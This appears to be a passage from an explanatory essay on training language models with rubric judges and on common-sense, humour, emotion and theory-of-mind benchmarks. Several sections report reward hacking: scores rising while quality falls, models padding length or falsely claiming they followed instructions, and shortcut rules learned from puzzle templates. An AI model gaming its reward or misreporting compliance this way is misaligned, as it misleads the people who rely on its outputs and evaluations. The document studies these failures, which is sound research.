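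In both cases, GPT-5.2 judged the stories in place of human readers. The human annotators compared only the final model with the starting one, and did not rate stories from the fixed-rubric models during training. The results therefore show that a score can rise without improvement in a stronger AI judge's assessment, but not that people would see no improvement. Motwani and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who described how a learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

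Mathematics allows a firmer test because a checker can verify the answers. When Tang and colleagues trained with JEPO on MATH, they also tracked accuracy without using it in training. In one run, accuracy rose and then fell slightly as training continued. They likened this to over-optimisation, since JEPO was optimising the probability of the reference answer rather than the accuracy they tracked.

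Even judges that were not used in training can disagree about whether a model has improved. On a creative writing test, training raised the average mark of Motwani and colleagues' model from 45.4 to 50.1 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and from 51.2 to 58.1 with DeepSeek V3.2. With Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, the mark fell from 40.8 to 40.0, although Claude chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

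A judge that gives absolute marks may end up giving nearly every attempt full marks, which leaves the advantages close to zero. Comparing attempts in pairs is one remedy, because some attempts must still win and others lose. When Motwani and colleagues replaced the comparisons with absolute marks but kept the gradual introduction of criteria, the win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. Writing-Zero, a method for training on stories, also uses pairwise comparison.

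Changing the target during training is meant to stop the model from exploiting any one criterion for long. For stories, this seems to matter less than using comparisons. With comparisons on a fixed rubric, the win rate was 69.6%, only about four points below the full method. In three other tests with the criteria in random order, win rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.0%. Changing the target did seem to preserve variety. The unpredictability of the model's word choices ended at 93% of its starting level, compared with 73% for the model trained on a fixed rubric with absolute marks.

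The pattern reversed on HealthBench. On the part of the test where several doctors had confirmed the criteria, training with a fixed rubric improved the score by 7.5%, adding the criteria gradually improved it by 23.9%, and also comparing answers in pairs raised the improvement to 25.4%. Motwani and colleagues explain that absolute marks are already reliable here because health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to verify.

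Motwani and colleagues' 13 general criteria also did better than rubrics written for each question, which improved the score by 10.5%. Gunjal and colleagues had found the opposite, but they used only four general criteria, such as being concise, while Motwani and colleagues built theirs from HealthBench's own marking criteria. A general rubric may work well when it matches the test's marking criteria, though some of the gain then comes from preparing for that test.

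The older remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Adding this penalty reduced the win rate for stories on FictionBench to 50.5%, almost exactly what no training would give. Motwani and colleagues report only one setting of the penalty, and a weaker one might have done less harm. Still, the result illustrates how a penalty on all change also prevents improvements.

Moonshot used narrower safeguards for K2. It penalised replies that exceeded a length limit set for each type of task, which keeps the model from raising its score simply by writing more. For requests with detailed instructions, it added a check for false claims that an instruction had been followed. Such measures work against tricks that developers already know about, but a model trained for longer may find others.

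Developers can also keep some checkable problems in the training mixture, so that at least part of the reward is hard to exploit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. Yin and colleagues found no clear advantage in a similar mixture, but their runs lasted only 60 updates. That may have been too short for a judge's errors to do enough damage for a more reliable reward to make a clear difference.

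## Common sense and the car wash question

Many questions about everyday life have a right answer that almost everyone accepts, so they need no rubric or AI judge. But there is no large supply of checked examples, so a model that answers them well has probably generalised, either from its training text or from training on other tasks. These questions therefore test generalisation without disputes over the right answer.

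The best-known example began on 15 February 2026, when a user of the social network Mastodon posted four chatbots' answers to a question about washing a car. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Four days later, the software company Opper published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. Opper sells access to models, as well as tools for adding context to prompts, so it has an interest in showing that models are unreliable without help.

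Some of the right answers were based on reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten further tries it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

Wunderlich also had a polling company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the models did better. The human figure is surprisingly low, and some people may have answered without reading carefully.

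### How distance and purpose combine

People have explained the failure in four ways. Models may have learned to associate short distances with walking. They may fail to work out the unstated condition that the car has to be at the car wash. The question may be ambiguous, or developers may not have trained models on such cases.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested the first two explanations on seven openly available models. They varied the distance $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

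$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk} \mid d) - \log p(\text{drive} \mid d)$$

A positive value means that the model favours walking. They also asked about going out for coffee, where the right answer does depend on distance. For the car wash, $s$ should be negative at every distance. Instead, all seven models showed much the same decline with distance on both errands, with the car wash scores lower by a roughly constant amount:

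$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta, \qquad \delta < 0$$

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. A score of 4.9 still means that "walk" was about 130 times as probable as "drive". Among the distances tested, "drive" first became more probable than "walk" at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

The first two explanations are therefore both partly right. The purpose of the trip influences the answer, but only as one consideration weighed against the short distance, when it should be decisive.

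One of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash in all six wordings of the question. Its preference for driving still grew with distance, as in the other models. It gave the right answer because it only weakly favoured walking, even to get coffee 10 metres away.

These measurements describe a model's first inclination, since it could not write out any reasoning. Its answer can change when it writes out reasoning. In Opper's test, where models had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once in ten tries.

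### Removing the hidden condition

GPT-OSS-120B illustrates a general problem with tests of this kind. A model that always recommends driving answers the car wash question correctly, but it would also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions. In one question in each pair, a hidden condition requires the more demanding option. The other changes a few words to remove that condition, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry.

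If $p_A$ is the probability that a model chooses the demanding option when the condition applies, and $p_R$ is the probability when it does not, the model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always drives scores 0. Each model answered each version seven times. The last column gives the success rate on the 16 questions most like the car wash, in which some object has to be at the destination:

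| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ | Object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

All ten models in the study applied conditions that were absent more often than they missed conditions that were present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that was present, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the demanding option in both versions. It would have got full marks on a test made up only of questions like the car wash one. The human results look somewhat better than they should, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

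On average, the ten models succeeded on 73% of the questions most like the car wash, compared with 92% or more on every other kind, such as questions that require noticing that a shop doesn't offer a service. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

CORE-100 also showed a risk in using rubrics as rewards. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers with a rubric that mentioned the hidden condition, even for the version of the question without it. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers to that version as wrong. With a neutral rubric that gave only the question and its correct answer, it graded 480 answers without a mistake. Training with the first rubric would reward a model for applying the hidden condition where it is absent, such as by advising someone to drive when they should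 walk.

### Whether the question is unfair

Some people blamed the question because it doesn't say where the car is, so a reader could imagine that it is already at the car wash. One model in Opper's test, Claude Opus 4.5, advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash.

Missing information does not appear to be the main problem. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question, using 20 attempts for each version of the prompt. The plain question produced no correct answers. Adding a description of the user's circumstances, including the car's location and whether it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%. Without that description, telling the model to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action raised it to 85%.

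Ambiguity therefore explains at most some of the failures. More direct evidence comes from Opper's *1x run results*, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended walking because this would "allow you to easily transport your car to the wash". The model recommended leaving the car behind even though its answer included the need to move it.

However, Jo tested only the version where driving is right, so the better prompt may have made the model more likely to recommend driving in general without improving its judgement. Li and colleagues tried three broadly similar instructions on four models, using both versions of their questions. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, and the gain was 0.04. The benefit can also disappear in longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times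 out of 100 with the same kind of instruction. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, the model gave no correct answers with one and six out of 20 with the other.

Scientists at IBM, which sells tools for adapting language models, argued that critics were reading too much into the puzzle. In *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Marina Danilevsky says such puzzles test whether a model can infer what a user means. She argues that a poor answer to a deliberately unclear question is not surprising, and that a chatbot that always asked for clarification would be unbearable. Her colleague Chris Hay says the models that fail are usually small or have "thinking" switched off.

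Opper's results support Hay only in part. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, fairly old model, was right every time. Opper used each provider's default settings, so some capable models may have answered without reasoning. IBM is right that a single puzzle is weak evidence about intelligence in general. Calling this puzzle murky is less persuasive, since most people understood it immediately and several models could answer it reliably.

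### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Another possibility is that models have the knowledge they need but don't apply it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and surrounded them with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Adding more numbers to a request made models less likely to succeed, much as the short distance in the car wash question distracts them from the purpose of the trip.

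These rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in daily use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already got wrong. Models often mentioned the impossibility and then helped anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of its answers. For all such answers from four models, Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact again, without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new answers were right, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the common sense but fail to use it.

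That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because Wu and colleagues repeated only the cases in which the model had noticed the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, these were 13% of its answers. In another 41%, it carried out the task without objecting, and in some of those it may have lacked the relevant knowledge. If raters prefer help to objections, training on human ratings could be part of the reason a model helps despite noticing a problem, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

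DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity in the study by Li and colleagues but came tenth out of 12 here, with 14.4%. GPT-5.4 came ninth out of ten in their study and fourth here. Choosing between two workable options seems to be a fairly separate skill from telling a user that a request makes no sense, although both depend on common sense.

### Attention from developers

Karpathy used the car wash question as an example in spring 2026. He also extended his account, arguing that a model's ability depends on how much attention a laboratory gives to the domain in training, as well as on whether the task can be checked.

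The addition is needed because, if ease of checking were all that mattered, models should find the car wash question easy. A program can check the answer just by looking for the word "drive". But nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what they train their models on, so one can afterwards attribute almost any failure to a lack of attention from developers. The unevenness that Li and colleagues found fits the idea, but it isn't obvious why developers would have paid more attention to closed shops than to cars that need washing.

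Paying attention to common sense would require producing examples. Li and colleagues drafted their questions with a language model, but they needed 22 paid annotators and three rounds of ratings to get 100 usable scenarios out of 141. They dropped several scenarios because people could reasonably disagree, for example about whether household bleach is suitable for a swimming pool or whether a jewellery shop will replace a watch battery. Checked examples of common sense are more expensive than arithmetic problems, but a large company could easily pay for thousands.

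For other simple puzzles, a program could write and mark endless versions. In the "Alice in Wonderland" problems, which Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026, Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is also his sister. Small changes of wording shifted the models' accuracy, even though the reasoning required was the same. A model that understood the relationship in general should hardly be affected, so the models seem to have relied partly on the form of the question.

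Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues trained a model on their questions. Such training would probably teach a model to answer the car wash question correctly, and perhaps others in which an object has to be at the destination. Whether it would help with the next puzzle that models get wrong depends on how well the training generalises, and more examples of the old puzzle cannot show that in advance.

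### Learning the answer from the internet

A famous question can also enter the training data by accident. Danilevsky said that people could no longer reproduce the failure because the models had learned from the discussion of it on Reddit.

Later polls by Opper suggest she was too optimistic. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still chose walking and 12 chose driving. The 22 included GPT-5.4 Mini, which is newer than the OpenAI models in the original test. In another Opper poll, walking got 36 of 49 votes. These polls include many older models, so they don't rule out that some recent ones have learned the answer.

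The puzzle's fame has helped a model answer it at least once. In a third Opper poll, Sonar Pro chose to take the car and cited "the AI car wash test" with numbered references, so it had evidently found a discussion of the puzzle online.

However, the question's fame is unlikely to explain why five models were right every time in Opper's early test. Opper published the test only four days after the Mastodon post, too soon for anyone to have trained and released a model on the discussion. One of the five, Claude Opus 4.6, also got every similar question right in the July 2026 tests by Li and colleagues. Those tests partly guard against memorised answers, because a model that had only learned to say "drive" would do badly on the versions where the car was not needed.

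### Scores on a broader test

SimpleBench covers a wider range of everyday reasoning, including space, time, social situations and trick questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that the test has 213 questions with six options each and that every model answers them five times. Nine people who answered some of the questions averaged 83.7%.

Scores have risen quickly. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists scores of 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, 56.7% for GPT-5 and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026, Claude Fable led with 81.9%, according to SimpleBench. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI scores, put Gemini 3.1 Pro second with 79.6%. A summary on the website Tabbit gives 86.6% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1, which would be the first score above the human average.

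It would be a mistake to attach much importance to the moment of crossing that line. With 213 questions and a success rate of about 84%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.837 \times 0.163}{213}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points, and an average of nine people is less certain still. The best models are now roughly level with this small group, after scoring half as much in the early tests.

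SimpleBench's instructions to think step by step and pick "the most realistic answer" hint that the obvious answer may be wrong, which may also make the benchmark easier than an unexpected question from a user. Wu and colleagues gave models a similar hint, to check first whether a task was feasible, and success on their impossible requests rose substantially. A model could therefore do very well on SimpleBench and still advise a user to walk to the car wash.

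It is unclear why scores rose. Developers may have trained on more puzzles of this kind, or skills from mathematics and programming may have carried over. DeepSeek's models allow a rough comparison, because the company built R1 from V3 by adding a lot of RL on checkable problems. R1 scored 30.9% on SimpleBench, compared with 18.9% for V3, but R1's additional training also included other material.

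### Explaining jokes

A test of humour comes closer to isolating the effect of training on tasks whose results can be checked. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, which asks models to explain the captions of about 300 cartoons, many of them from *The New Yorker*. In one cartoon, a politician in a forest tells an audience of animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A complete explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels as an insult and that the word has a double meaning here.

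The joke's double meaning is a fact about it, even though people may disagree about whether the joke is funny. HumorBench tests only for such facts, 499 in all, and GPT-4o judges whether each explanation includes the relevant ones. The facts serve as something close to an answer key, but they don't cover whether a joke is funny.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an especially useful case because its RL training covered only scientific, mathematical and similar problems. On the 100 facts that models most often missed, it scored 51.2%, compared with 39.6% for V3. R1, whose training also included other subjects, scored the same as R1-Zero. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, trained to reason on mathematics and code, also did better than the model it came from.

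Answer format is less likely to explain these gains than some of the gains from mathematics training described earlier, because V3 already got 72.2% of the full set of facts right and so could clearly give usable explanations. But R1-Zero and Phi-4 included their reasoning in the text that the judge read, and a longer explanation is more likely to include the right fact. Narad and colleagues cut every answer to its last 1,000 tokens, which is still much longer than the 200 words they had asked for. The difference on the hard questions is also only about one and a half times the standard error expected for two separate samples of 100.

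The judge agreed with human experts on 92% of a sample of 300 decisions. It wrongly accepted about 15% of inadequate explanations and wrongly rejected 6.5% of good ones, so Narad and colleagues treat their scores as upper limits. Treating them this way is reasonable for the hard questions but doubtful for the full set, where most explanations are good. If a model's true success rate were 80%, the judge would wrongly reject about 5% of all the model's explanations and wrongly accept only 3%, so the measured score would be too low.

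Narad and colleagues also found that models that did well at science and abstract puzzles tended to explain jokes well. This is weaker evidence of transfer, because larger and newer models tend to be better at everything. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on the full set, 87.5%.

Reasoning practice did not make up for missing knowledge. On the hard questions, the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 32.9%, while GPT-4o, an older and larger model without reasoning training, scored 42.7%. One of those questions depends on recognising a toy fish that sings "Take Me to the River", which a model cannot learn about by practising algebra.

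## Recognising and responding to feelings

To reply well to the friend whose dog died, a model has to recognise what she feels, which may include guilt as well as grief. It also has to work out what she believes, for instance that an earlier visit to the vet would have saved the dog. Then it has to write something that makes her feel better. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and they differ in who can judge whether an answer is right.

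People are the best authorities on their own feelings, but tests of emotional intelligence describe invented characters, so psychologists decide what those characters feel. Puzzles about beliefs are easier to mark because the answer follows from the story. For example, a character who has left the room doesn't see what happens there next. Whether a reply comforts someone depends on that person's reaction, which no expert or answer key can replace.

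### Psychologists' tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published multiple-choice tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took every test ten times. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for what Alfonso feels are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Other questions are about handling an emotion, such as what to do when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting.

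| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the answer key | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion that fits a short situation | A theory of how people's judgements of events cause emotions | 78 | 60 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Two emotions that fit a longer story | Patterns of cues from theory and earlier research | 85 | 67 |
| STEM | The most effective action for someone upset | Experts | 78 | 52 |
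| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts they would have when upset at work | A division of coping strategies into helpful and harmful | 86 | 56 |
| GECo Management | What they would do about another person's emotion | A theory of conflict management | 75 | 45 |

On average, the models scored 81% and people 56%. The human scores come from the studies that validated the tests, whose participants were mostly students. For another part of the project, Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, with 90 to 97 people taking each test. These adults averaged about 62%, which would narrow the models' lead from 25 points to 19.

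The two GECo tests also ask people something slightly different from what they ask a model. On GECo Regulation, two of the four thoughts are helpful and two are harmful, and choosing one of each earns half a mark. Random guessing would therefore score

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 1 + \tfrac{4}{6} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0 = 0.5$$

or 50%, and people scored only 56%. They probably know more about coping than that. But the instructions ask what they would think, and someone who tends to brood over criticism can honestly say so and lose marks. A model has no such habits to report and can pick whatever psychologists recommend. Without the two GECo tests, the models' lead over the original samples is still about 21 points, so this doesn't explain it away.

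Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the questions. The full question lists for the other three tests are online, and the training text may well have included them. Copyright protects the GECo Regulation questions, and the models' lead on that test was as large as on any other, but its human score is also the least meaningful.

A high score on any of the five tests means that a model agrees with psychologists about invented people. This is a reasonable goal, and text prediction would be expected to teach it, since the training text includes psychology textbooks and many stories about how people feel. Practice at reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 84%, five points more than ChatGPT-4, but DeepSeek V3 matched o1 without the long RL on checkable problems that produced R1. On GECo Management, o1 scored eight points lower than ChatGPT-4.

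Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, with answers. If a model can do this well, developers could use it to produce many checkable questions about emotions for RLVR. The 467 adults took both versions and averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. These averages were close because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. Scores rose from 69% to 93% on the new version of STEM and fell from 68% to 47% on the new version of GEMOK-Blends.

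When people score low on a test written by ChatGPT-4, they may have misread the emotions in the story, or ChatGPT-4 may have written a bad answer key, and no independent fact would settle which. On several of the new GEMOK-Blends questions, only a few people chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked correct. Training on such questions would teach a model to agree with ChatGPT-4. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a model can draft questions but that developers still need to try them out on people.

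Developers have since replaced all six models with stronger ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The tests also leave out much of what makes feelings difficult to read. Each question contains all the relevant information and offers a short list of answers, whereas the friend may say only that the house is quiet. The tests also don't require a model to write a reply to her after it picks "grief and guilt" from the list.

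### OpenAI's claim for text prediction

A few weeks after these tests, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. The company had enlarged it mainly by using more data and computing power for text prediction. GPT-4.5 doesn't write out any thinking before it replies. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI claimed that the model's size helped it understand people better and gave it greater "EQ" (emotional quotient).

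The announcement illustrates this with a user who is struggling after failing a test. GPT-4.5 sympathises in a few sentences and asks whether the user wants to talk about it or would prefer a distraction. A contrasting reply offers six numbered suggestions, including a study plan and a meeting with the teacher. In three comparisons, human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to the older GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of requests. Using human judges is an advantage over most of the conversation scores described earlier, but the announcement gives no score on a test of emotional skill.

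If the improvement did come from text prediction, it would be good evidence that imitation can teach skills that training with checkers cannot. But OpenAI says it also developed new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones, and credits these with a better grasp of nuance and more natural conversation. GPT-4.5 also went through SFT and RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* similarly attributes broader knowledge and better "associative thinking" to text prediction, and better collaboration with people to the new techniques.

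The example about the failed test looks more like a result of that later training. A base model can already write the shorter reply because its training text includes both kinds, and training on human ratings can make it more likely to do so. Text prediction may contribute in less visible ways, for instance by helping a model recognise that a user who jokes about a failure is upset by it. We cannot tell how much each stage contributed from one chosen example in an announcement.

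Even so, none of the stages that OpenAI credits with the better conversation depends on a checker, as far as OpenAI describes them. They involve imitating text, other models or human judgements. In mathematics, where a program can check answers, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems from one year of the AIME competition, while o3-mini, a much cheaper model that had learned to reason at length, solved 87.3%. The contrast fits Karpathy's view that practice works best where a program can mark the attempts, but fits less well with his view that imitation is weak. However, OpenAI warned that this form of imitation was so expensive that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers.

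### Puzzles about what people believe

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In the best-known puzzle, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look when she comes back. Anyone who answers "in the box" has confused what they know with what Sally knows. Harder puzzles involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. A second-order question could be, for example, where Anne thinks Sally will look. A fourth-order question is about what one person thinks a second person thinks a third person thinks a fourth person believes.

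A program can generate many such stories with their answers, which makes them suitable for RLVR. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that RL improved their small models by about 40% on Hi-ToM, a set of nested puzzles. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 84.5%, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o and 70.2% for DeepSeek V3. The models were trained only on questions up to the third order, but they could then answer fourth-order ones. Their performance in mathematics didn't change.

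The smallest model's result gives reason to doubt that this is generalisation from easier questions to harder ones, though it at first looks like a clear case. That model has only half a billion parameters, yet its score on fourth-order questions, which Lu and colleagues describe as extremely challenging for people, rose from 23.8% to 85.8%.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested whether a small model trained on theory-of-mind puzzles learns a general skill. They used three collections of puzzles. Hi-ToM contains stories that follow a template, FANToM contains natural conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM contains stories designed to be difficult for language models. They trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on each possible combination of the collections, using 900 questions from each collection included.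 A correct answer earned one point, and putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places earned another 0.1.

They kept two other sets of questions for testing. OpenToM contains stories about false beliefs that a language model wrote. The FANToM list questions use the same kind of conversations as the training questions, but instead of choosing between two options, the model has to name everyone who knows a certain fact. These are some of the results, in per cent:

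| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model improved greatly on the puzzles it was trained on but hardly at all on the others. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. Training on one collection often made a model slightly worse at another, and training on ExploreToM cut the FANToM score by almost half. Even training on all three collections didn't help with OpenToM, although varied training is supposed to make a skill more general.

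### Signs of a shortcut

A model could understand beliefs better and still score poorly on new tests. OpenToM, for example, also asks about matters such as how full a character thinks a container is, and a model could fail on that part of the question. Sarangi and Salam therefore looked for more direct signs that the models had learned shortcuts.

After training on FANToM, the model answered more than 90% of the two-option questions correctly. If it could judge what each person in a conversation knew with 90% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get a list of four people completely right about $0.9^4 = 66\%$ of the time. But it answered only 40.9% of the list questions correctly, slightly less than before training. What it had learned worked for the two-option questions but didn't carry over to list questions about the same kind of conversation.

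The untrained model's score of 27.0% on FANToM may explain how this happened. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the model must often have preferred the wrong one, perhaps because it assumed that everyone knew what had been said. Learning to prefer the other option would raise the score a lot, even if the model ignored who was present. Sarangi and Salam tried to prevent this by adding questions on which such a rule fails, but the list results suggest that they only partly succeeded.

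A second sign comes from the nested questions in Hi-ToM. Someone who works through the beliefs one at a time should find the longer chains harder, as the untrained model generally did. Training reversed the order:

| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
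| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model that practised on the first three orders did best on the fourth, which it had not practised on, and worst on the simplest questions. Practice on fourth-order questions alone cut the score on first-order questions by about 31 points. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had found regularities in the template that become more useful as the questions get longer. Lu and colleagues interpreted the same success on fourth-order questions as generalisation.

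Sarangi and Salam do not identify the regularity, but a likely candidate is that the object's original place is more often the right answer when a question names more characters. Suppose the characters leave one at a time and never speak to each other afterwards. The answer to a nested question is then the place where the object was when the first of the named characters left. The more characters a question names, the more likely it is that one of them left before anyone moved the object. A model that had learned to give the original place would therefore do well on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones, as the model trained only on fourth-order questions did.

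The longer version of this rule, which involves finding the first person to leave, is correct reasoning for these stories, but it fails when someone looks through a window or gets a phone call. A shortcut can be a rule that is valid only in the situations the model practised on, and the model can earn full reward legitimately by using it. The answer key was always right, so a better checker would not have helped, though more varied stories might have.

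In this experiment, practice on one kind of belief puzzle didn't carry over to another, whereas practice in mathematics carried over to programming in most of the earlier experiments. This makes it less likely that practice on checkable questions about people is enough to produce social skill. But the experiment used one model of 7 billion parameters and fairly small sets of questions, so a larger model with broader practice might still learn something more general.

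### Training on a simulated person's mood

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a model directly to comfort people, which emotion tests and belief puzzles do not require. In place of a checker, they used a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, which plays a person with a problem and keeps track of how that person feels.

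Each simulated user has a persona with an age, occupation, hobbies and way of speaking. It also has a detailed account of what has gone wrong, a general goal of having a heart-to-heart talk, and an intention that it must not reveal. There are eight such intentions, including wanting helpful advice, someone to listen, or praise for what one did. Wang and colleagues prepared 500 of these scenarios for training and 100 for testing.

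After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 considers what the reply was trying to express, whether it suits the user's goal and hidden intention, and what the user would think and feel about it. It then gives the change in the user's mood as a number $\Delta_t$ between −10 and 10. The mood $e_t$ runs from 0 to 100, and the reward is the mood after the last reply:

$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

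DeepSeek-V3 then writes the user's reply to match the new mood. The user says thank you and goodbye if the mood score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls very low. Otherwise the conversation ends after eight or ten replies (the paper gives both numbers).

In one published conversation, a user says that neither their colleagues nor their boss liked an idea they suggested at work. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel that the other person is determined to help. The trained model first writes a private note that the user feels rejected and that the meeting has hurt their self-esteem. It then replies that being turned down in front of everyone must have been rough and that it is there to listen.

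The user adds that the boss interrupted and said the idea lacked depth. The model answers that ideas based on solid expertise deserve a fair hearing and that ignoring the user's view is a loss for everyone. When the user asks what to do, it suggests talking to the boss alone, presenting the idea again with better framing, or taking time to rethink. The user still lacks confidence, and the model notes that they need sincere encouragement. It replies that speaking up took courage and that pushing for a healthier workplace "is leadership".

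The paper gives no mood scores for this conversation. If the user's mood had started at 50 and the four replies had raised it by 6, 7, 2 and 9, the final mood would have been 74 and the reward 0.74.

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it with two RL algorithms: PPO, which Yin and colleagues also used, and GRPO, which compares several attempts with their average. With each algorithm, they trained one version that thinks before replying and one that replies directly:

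| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO, direct | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO, direct | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |

The first two columns give the simulated users' average final mood. In the emotional support test, 76% of conversations with the original model ended with a mood below 10. After PPO with thinking, 9% did. The average mood was then about the same as with GPT-4o (79.9) and not far below that with Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4), which led this test at the time.

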